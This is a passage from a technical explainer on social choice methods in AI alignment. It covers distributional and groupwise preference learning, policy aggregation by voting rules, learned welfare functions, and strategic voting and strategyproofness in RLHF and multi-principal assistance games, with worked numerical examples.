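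A single ranking is easy to beat, because it counts as predicting 100% or 0% for every pair. If people split 60–40, its squared error is at least 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% has no error. The comparison is still relevant to behaviour, since a policy trained heavily on one Bradley–Terry model will mostly give the answer with the higher score. But it doesn't show that the set predicts votes better than an ordinary reward model does.

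A set of reward functions can also match the votes on every pair without revealing the real camps. As in the first section, the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A produce the same ties as B, A, C and C, A, B, so a set built from either pair of voters is perfectly calibrated for both. If the people hold the first two rankings but the agent learns the second two, it could offer B, which is nobody's favourite, and omit A, which half the people rank first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't distinguish these cases, and that doing so would take rankings of, or choices among, more than two answers.

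A calibrated set might also contain a reward function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers does limited damage to calibration, but their definition of an outlier depends on how much people disagree. A reward function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with the population is more than *b* times the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin. The theorem limits the total weight of outliers to 1/(*b* − 1). In one of the datasets, the majority's average share is 63%, so even the best reward function disagrees with annotators at least 37% of the time. Because disagreement can't exceed 100%, outliers can exist there only if *b* is below 2.7, which makes the limit on their weight at least 59%. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly where people largely agree. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often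 safer than reproducing the population's views.

### Different policies for different groups

An agent often knows something about its users, such as their age or saved instructions. If each user belonged to exactly one group, the agent could run Nash learning separately to find a maximal lottery for each group. But a user may belong to several groups, such as older people, coffee experts and people who work from home, and the agent can give that user only one lottery. Treating every combination of K groups as a new group would produce up to 2ᴷ groups, most with few people in them.

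Brodkey and colleagues deal with overlapping groups by maintaining a lottery and a weight for each group:

1. A user arrives. The agent mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups according to their weights.
2. It shows the user two options, one drawn from this mix and the other drawn evenly from the remaining options.
3. The user chooses one. Every group that includes the user shifts its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, with a correction for how likely the agent was to show that pair.
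4. A group gains weight if its lottery favoured the winner more than the mix did, and loses weight if it favoured the winner less.
5. After the last comparison, the agent's final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds.

They prove that, with enough data, no fixed lottery beats this policy by much in pairwise votes within any group. Each group therefore gets the same distortion bound that a maximal lottery has for the whole population. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

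The coffee experiment mentioned earlier had 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers compared each method's policy with the best fixed lottery for each group. No lottery could move too far from an even split. The distortion of the group that fared worst was, on average:

| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of six answers |
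|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, with only one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Even split, no learning | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The groupwise method had the lowest distortion in every coffee group, but giving everyone a random coffee came close and did better than both methods that learned a single lottery. Learning one lottery for everyone raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. In the second study, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" An even split among the answers did badly there, partly because two of the six were wrong.

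These results are much better than the theory guarantees. In the main experiments, the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, and when people make no errors, the worst-case bound on distortion is infinite. The bound on pairwise votes still applies, but with about 3,000 people and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that no lottery beats the policy by a margin above about 0.84 across the whole population, where 1 would mean winning every comparison. When the researchers added Bradley–Terry errors with β = 4, the coffee result was similar, 1.09 compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

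The choice of groups also matters. A group whose members want different things gains little from having its own lottery, and a minority that the agent can't recognise from the available information gets no separate protection. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a tenth of the data, which they left out of the tests.

### Agents that act over many steps

The agents described so far make one choice at a time. An agent that inspects warehouses or drives a car takes many actions, each of which affects what it can do next. In this setting, people have preferences over whole policies.

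Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, assume that the agent has already learned each person's reward function by observing how that person acts. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of these rewards, so adding them up would give arbitrary weight to some people. (The next section covers people who behave strategically to influence the agent.)

A vote over policies avoids this problem but seems impossible to carry out. With five warehouses that can each be in three conditions, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible situations. If the agent can inspect one warehouse or none, it has six options in each situation, which makes 6²⁴³, or about 10¹⁸⁹, fixed policies.

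The Borda count normally scores an option by counting the options each person ranks below it. Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead. They represent each policy as a point in a many-dimensional solid, given by the share of time an agent following the policy spends taking each action in each situation. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume that contains policies they like less. Their version of the Borda count picks the policy with the highest total score across people. Another rule, *max-quantile*, picks the policy that makes the lowest score any person gives as high as possible.

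In the simplest case, there is one situation with two actions, and a policy is the share of time *t* spent on the first action. Ann and Cal want the first action and each give the policy a score of *t*, while Ben wants the second and gives it 1 − *t*. Borda maximises the total score, 2*t* + (1 − *t*) = 1 + *t*, so the agent always takes the first action. Under max-quantile, the agent divides its time equally between the two actions. Multiplying Ann's rewards by ten changes neither result.

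Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy gets a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, from everyone, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The policy at the solid's centre of mass does this, but it doesn't take anyone's preferences into account, so max-quantile searches for a policy with a higher minimum score. It tries a target score, uses linear programming to check whether any policy gets at least that score from everyone, and then raises or lowers the target accordingly.

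Volume has a weakness similar to Borda's problem with near-copies, so whoever lists the actions can shift the result. If the first action is listed twice under different names, the policies form a triangle instead of a line, and policies that spend most of their time on the two versions combined take up more of its area. Ann's and Cal's scores fall to t² and Ben's rises to 1 − t², so max-quantile now spends about 71% of the time on the first action.

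In the researchers' warehouse simulation, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and incident penalties were on a different scale for each person. The table shows the results after rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Highest reward for the worst off | 0.286 | 0.221 |
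| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

An agent that maximised total reward almost ignored one person. A second version had ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses. Max-quantile again had the lowest Gini index, but Borda had higher Nash welfare (0.680 versus 0.647).

This comparison favours the voting rules, because the first two rules used the original scales while the evaluation removed them. That is the right test if the scales are arbitrary, as Alamdari and colleagues assume. But if someone's penalties are larger because an incident would harm them more, the voting rules discard the information that a utilitarian wants. Comparing Borda with a total of the rescaled rewards would show how much of the gain comes from voting and how much from rescaling.

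### Learning what a society values

Two people may choose different routes for a car because one cares more about safety, or because they disagree about which route is safer. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate these reasons by showing each person two sequences of actions and asking which is better for each value, such as safety or comfort, and which the person prefers overall.

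From these answers, the agent infers a reward function for each value, which the whole society shares. It also infers how people weigh the values against one another. Each person's weights add up to 1, and their overall utility for a sequence is the weighted sum of its value rewards. The agent groups people as follows:

1. Assign each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall choices.
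2. Adjust the value rewards and each cluster's weights to fit the answers, using a Bradley–Terry model.
3. Train a policy that can follow any set of weights, and let it act in the environment.
4. Ask some of the people about the new action sequences, then return to step 1.

Step 4 is there because a reward function that fits a fixed set of comparisons may be wrong about behaviour that only a trained policy produces. The agent also balances predicting individual choices accurately, which favours more clusters, against keeping the clusters distinct, which favours fewer.

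Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated societies. In one, 15 simulated people had five different sets of weights for a firefighter's professionalism and for saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 simulated people had 14 sets of weights for a car's progress, safety and comfort. They ran each method ten times and measured how well it predicted overall preferences on new comparisons:

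| Method | Firefighters | Clusters | Car | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 4–5 | 90.8% | 4–6 |
| Earlier method with evenly spaced weights | 92.2% | 2–4 | 89.0% | 5–9 |
| Earlier clustering method, fixed data only | 91.5% | 2 | 77.1% | 1–5 |

For the car, the new method does only slightly better than the second, although it uses fewer clusters. The new questions in step 4 give it a large advantage over the third method, whose policies were useless in both environments even though it predicted firefighters' preferences fairly well. Other designs could fail in the same way, because accurate predictions of people's choices don't guarantee that an agent will behave well.

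The simulated people fit the method's assumptions closely, because they agreed on what each value means and combined the values by adding them. Real people may disagree about what counts as safe, and some would refuse to trade safety for any amount of comfort. Even in the simulation, fewer than half of the clusters' firefighter policies were on the known frontier of best trade-offs, though most came close. Different clusters also sometimes ended up with the same policy.

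The method also does not make the group's decision. It describes the camps and prepares a policy for each, which is enough if everyone can have their own car. If the group shares one ambulance service, someone still has to choose between the policies or combine them.

### Learning the welfare function

An agent could learn how to make that choice from human judgments too. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, assume that a policymaker judges options by a *power mean* of people's utilities:

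M(u) = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At *p* = 1, this is average utility. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options the same way Nash welfare does. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. Values between 0 and 1 give the prioritarian rules from the first section.

Suppose option X gives half the people a utility of 4 and the other half 1. The table shows the equal utility for everyone that a policymaker would consider just as good:

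| *p* | Equal utility as good as X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1.6 |
| Minus infinity | 1 |

If the policymaker prefers 2 for everyone over X, then *p* must be below 0. If they prefer X over 1.6 for everyone, *p* must be above −1. These two comparisons narrow their view of fairness to a *p* between −1 and 0. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a power mean from a reasonable number of such comparisons, or from numerical welfare judgments, even if the judgments are noisy.

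The agent first needs to know everyone's utilities on a common scale with a meaningful zero. Ballots don't provide these, so this method works only in a design that already measures strength of preference. Policymakers may also disagree about *p*, and combining their judgments is another social choice problem.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) distinguishes two ways for an agent that acts over many steps to apply a power mean. The agent can apply it to each person's expected total reward, or apply it to people's totals in each possible run and then average the results. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a utility of 3 and which gets 1. Each patient's expected utility is 2, so under maximin the toss is worth 2 by the first method. It is worth only 1 by the second, because one patient always gets 1. The first method suits policies that run many times, so luck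 can even out, and the second suits a single run.

### Amending written rules

OpenAI's collective alignment exercise, described in the first section, used rankings to revise a written document, the Model Spec. The exercise produced between 30,000 and 120,000 pairwise comparisons, while the Moral Machine produced 18 million.

A written rule can cover prompts that nobody ranked, and it is easier for outsiders to read and criticize than a list of learned weights. But rankings don't determine the wording of a rule. OpenAI still had to judge which disagreements justified a change and what the change should be, so this design relies on the developer's judgment where the other designs use a formula.

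## What if people vote strategically?

In the running example, 55 people rank A, B, C, 45 rank B, C, A, and B wins the Borda count. The 55 can change that by pretending to prefer C to B:

| Borda points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 110 | 145 | 45 |
| The 55 report A, C, B | 110 | 90 | 100 |

A now wins. Thirty-six of the 55 would be enough, because each false ballot takes one point from B.

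The false ballots misstate only the order of B and C, so in RLHF the 55 could lie only when comparing those two and answer truthfully about the other two pairs. An ideal reward model would then score A about 0.27 above B instead of 0.53 below it. It would also score C above B, although all 100 people prefer B to C. The false ballots reduce average utility from 0.945 to 0.55 in the first population, but happen to raise it from 0.145 to 0.55 in the second.

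Lying can also backfire. If the 45 expect the trick and report C, B, A, then C wins with 145 points. C is the worst result for the 55, and everyone prefers B to C.

Majority-based rules would choose A from the honest ballots here, and the 45 couldn't prevent it. But strategic voting can still work under these rules. In the earlier cycle, 40 people rank A, B, C, 35 rank B, C, A, and 25 rank C, A, B, and the Kemeny rule chooses A. If the 35 report C, B, A instead, C beats both of the others by 60 to 40 and wins, so the 35 get their second choice rather than their last.

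### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that few rules are. Suppose a rule

- accepts every possible set of rankings,
- always picks exactly one winner, without using chance, and
- allows at least three different options to win, depending on the ballots.

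Then either the rule is not strategyproof, or it has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The original proofs used Arrow's theorem. Roughly, we can find a group ranking of x and y by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one wins. If the rule is strategyproof, the resulting rankings satisfy independence and Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

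Each condition matters. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. If preferences are structured as in the earlier tax example, choosing the median voter's favourite rate is also strategyproof. Someone who wants a rate below the median can't pull the median down by asking for an even lower one.

Choosing the winner partly by chance helps only a little. Gibbard later proved that every strategyproof random rule is a lottery over rules where only one voter's ballot counts and rules where only two options can ever win. If the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, the only one left is *random dictatorship*, which draws a voter at random and picks their favourite (in the running example, A 55% of the time and B 45%). Voters can therefore manipulate maximal lotteries as well.

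The theorem guarantees only that a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences in some situation. It does not show how often such situations arise or whether a voter would recognise one.

### From ballots to rewards

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reward learning. The paper assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If every answer has a feature of its own, labellers can rank the answers in any order, so a strategyproof learning method would also be a strategyproof voting rule.

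They prove that with *k* labellers, any such method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, and all value the same second choice almost as highly. Its total utility is nearly 10, but a random dictatorship never picks it. It picks one of the favourites instead, each of which has a total utility of only about 1.

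Methods that ignore strategy have the opposite problem. Suppose one labeller cares only about detail and another only about warmth. A developer learns their weights separately and chooses the answer with the highest total reward.

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total reward, honest labellers | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total reward if the first claims to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

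The first labeller answers comparisons as if warmth were a fault, which cancels out the second labeller's answers. This raises the first labeller's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against a maximin method, because someone who pretends to be badly off under X gets the protection meant for the worst off.

One labeller can do much more damage if the others' preferences are mild. Suppose ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and the method accepts weights of up to 1. An eleventh slightly prefers an inaccurate answer that happens to be full of emoji. None of the eleven cares about emoji, but the eleventh claims to give them a weight of 1. With suitable features, the emoji answer narrowly wins, and total utility falls from about 1 to 0.01.

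### Taking the median

The remedy that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose uses medians, as in the tax example:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeller's comparisons, to estimate that labeller's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labeller's answers make plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
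4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three labellers give a feature weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is −0.1, so an agent that maximises average utility reduces the feature. The third labeller can reverse that by claiming a weight of 1. The median is 0.2, so the new method increases the feature, and the first labeller can't stop it by claiming −100.

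The guarantee applies only if the agent can adjust every feature independently. In the example with X and Y, the agent can't add detail without losing warmth, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Many real answers involve similar trade-offs.

When the reported weights are known exactly, the method is fully strategyproof. When they are estimated, a labeller might still gain from lying, because an estimation error can change the sign of a median. The upper bound on this gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

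With k labellers who each answer n questions, the bound on lost welfare has two parts. The part from using the median instead of the average shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of labellers grows, while the part from estimation error grows like k√(d/n). If there were ten times as many labellers, each would have to answer 100 times as many questions to keep the second part from growing.

The first part is also too optimistic in general, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average in large groups. This is true if people differ symmetrically but can fail otherwise. In an earlier example, 60 people give bluntness a weight of 0.28 and detail 0.96, while 40 give them −0.96 and 0.28. The median weights are 0.28 and 0.96, but the average weight on bluntness is −0.216. If the agent can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1, the median method makes answers as blunt as possible.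 Average utility is then 0.47, compared with 0.90 if the agent used the average weights, and adding more people in the same proportions doesn't reduce the gap.

### One set of possible impacts

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave estimation aside and ask what a model does to people once it is in use. They describe its work as a series of choices between two answers. Let α be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let the model choose the first with probability σ(α · θ), where θ is the model's own list of weights. The model's *impact* is

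ψ(θ) = E[α(σ(α · θ) − ½)],

averaged over the choices it faces. The welfare of person *n*, compared with deciding by coin toss, is then θₙ · ψ, where θₙ is that person's weights. So one list of numbers, ψ, determines everyone's welfare.

Take the same 60 and 40 people, and suppose half of the model's choices are between answers that differ by one unit of bluntness, and half between answers that differ by one unit of detail. Everyone wants more detail. The possible impacts form a square, because the model can choose the blunter answer anywhere from never to always, and likewise the more detailed one. Different aims choose different points in this square:

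| Aim | Chooses the blunter answer | Chooses the more detailed answer | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Never | Always | 0.226 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% of the time | Always | 0.161 |
| Majority vote on each question | Always | Always | 0.118 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the set of possible impacts is always convex, so any mix of two possible impacts is also possible. Maximising average utility means choosing the possible impact that lies farthest in the direction of people's average weights. A random dictatorship mixes everyone's ideal points. A developer can also limit harm by ruling out every impact that leaves anyone's welfare below a chosen floor.

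A single model can implement a random dictatorship without drawing a person for each question. If it gives the blunter answer 60% of the time, everybody has the same expected welfare as they would under the draw.

Majority voting on each question is strategyproof here as well. This is consistent with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem because each question has only two answers and a vote on one question has no effect on the others. The theorem would apply if the model had to choose among three answers to one prompt.

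Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that RLHF on pooled, error-free labels is strategyproof if the model faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training. Yet in the example at the start of this section, the 55 supporters of A gained by lying. Whether they gain depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the model uses the fitted probabilities to choose between the two answers in a random pair, the lies make it choose C over B more often, which the 55 dislike, without making it choose A more often overall. Lying helps them when further training pushes the policy towards the single answer with the highest score.

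If people make Bradley–Terry errors, even this version of RLHF gives each person a reason to answer as if all their preferences were stronger. In the first population at β = 5, a majority vote picks B, the better option on average, only because the 55 who prefer A don't choose it consistently. If they always mark A, its share rises from 34.5% to about 55%, and it wins. This is hard to call lying, because each answer names the option they really prefer.

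### One person's effect on others

To measure one person's effect on another, Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the model trained on everyone's data with a model trained without that person. The effect of person *n* on person *m* is

Γₙₘ = θₘ · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ),

where ψ₋ₙ is the impact without *n*. For example, suppose a random dictatorship serves two of the people who like bluntness and one who dislikes it. The third person's participation reduces the share of blunter answers from 100% to two-thirds. That raises their own welfare by 0.16 and lowers each of the others' by 0.047.

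In theory, a random dictatorship can lose nearly all the available welfare, for example when most people weakly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the actual loss on four sets of human choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the larger and smaller camps, where 1 means unanimity. The last column shows the correlation between two estimates of people's effects on one another, each made from half of the data.

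| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The loss from requiring strategyproofness is larger where people disagree more. Some of that disagreement may be estimation error, though, because random errors in the fitted weights would make people look more divided than they are. The weights predicted only 60% of people's held-out Moral Machine choices, compared with 88% for kidneys. The low correlations also mean that, outside the kidney data, the method can't yet reliably identify who affects whom.

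On the chatbot data, which covers 2,387 people, RLHF, a random dictatorship and even the policy that maximised average utility each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average utility. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

### Learning from costly actions

In an *assistance game*, an agent helps a person whose aims it doesn't know, and infers those aims from the person's behaviour instead of asking. The two share a goal, so the person has a reason to teach the agent well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends this to an agent that serves several people with different aims, which gives each of them a reason to mislead it.

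Suppose an agent sets the temperature of a shared office to the average of what two people choose for their own rooms. One chooses 18°. The other wants 22° but would get 20° by choosing honestly. Setting their own room to 26° would bring the average to 22°. A December follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best misleading behaviour against a common family of learning methods, so people can't rely on such manipulation being too hard to compute.

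If the demonstration has no consequences of its own, it is just a ballot in another form, and Gibbard's theorem applies. But the person in the example has to sit in a room at 26°. Suppose their discomfort is the square of the distance from 22°, and discomfort in their own room counts β times as much as discomfort in the shared office. (This β is unrelated to the inverse temperature.) Their best choice is then 22 + 4/(1 + 4β) degrees:

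| β | Temperature they choose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26° |
| 1 | 22.8° |
| 10 | 22.1° |

If people choose from a fixed list of actions, a large enough loss from misleading the agent can make them completely honest. Suppose the agent's later behaviour can make a difference of at most 10 to someone, and each misleading action loses them at least 1. If they must pick one action and repeat it more than ten times, a misleading choice loses them more than 10 in total, which is more than they could gain from it.

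Smaller penalties for false votes also help. Suppose three people vote by plurality on three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them has utilities of 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05. If the other two vote for this person's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while voting for the second choice secures 0.4. But if voting for an option also means using it once, the false vote loses 0.15 from using the second choice instead of the first, and gains only 0.07 from the result. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of possible utilities give someone a reason to vote falsely without this requirement, and a ninth do with it.

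In practice, people may have to lose much more from a misleading demonstration before they will give an honest one. In a small simulated grid world, the strategic person became honest only when their own demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the agent's later behaviour. In the July paper, Fickinger and colleagues note that the demonstration matters less the more often the agent acts afterwards. This is a problem for a model that learns from a few demonstrations and then serves people for months.

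Honest actions can also reveal too little about what people value. If two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and at 0, 0.4, 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore let people choose repeatedly, and the agent carries out each person's choice only if it is new. People who want their rewards early then choose their options from most to least valued, which reveals their rankings.

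### How serious is the problem?

Strategic voting is probably a small problem among anonymous paid labellers. Most have little at stake in how the model behaves, and none of them can see the others' answers. In the running example, one false ballot reduces B's 35-point lead by only one point. But if one person labels most of the comparisons on a narrow subject, that person largely decides how the model handles it. Careless answers and guesses about what the developer wants are likely to be more common than attempts to steer the model, though there seem to be no published measurements of how often labellers make such attempts.

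Organised groups are a greater risk because they can coordinate the 36 false ballots that no individual could supply. The clearest real case, though it involved tweets instead of rankings, is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Pranksters had it making racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to both how extreme their messages were and how many they sent.

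A strategyproof rule would address only part of that. It removes the incentive to exaggerate, but someone with ten accounts still has ten chances of being drawn in a random dictatorship. It also doesn't stop people from trading votes. Suppose two people disagree on two questions, and each cares more about a different one. Both gain if each votes the other's way on the question they care less about. Such trades can raise average utility, because they reflect how much people care, but they can also harm everyone outside the deal.

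Participants in public consultations have some reason to answer strategically, because they know that their answers may change the model. Those who care most are the most likely to take part, and campaigners can tell supporters how to answer. Rating scales and vote budgets also let participants exaggerate how strongly they feel. OpenAI recruited the participants in its collective alignment exercise and decided for itself what to change, so false answers had no automatic effect. A consultation that anyone could join, with a formula that turned answers directly into rewards, would be much easier to manipulate. Organisers could measure strategic answering by telling a random half of the participants that their answers will count and the other half that they are only for research.

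Whether a strategyproof method is worthwhile depends on how much harm manipulation would otherwise do. On the chatbot data, a random dictatorship loses 26% of the available welfare even if nobody intended to lie, which seems a lot to give up when the voters are paid labellers. A consultation can lose less if the subject divides into separate questions with two answers each, which can be decided by majority vote. Nobody acting alone then has a reason to lie, but majority votes ignore how strongly people feel.
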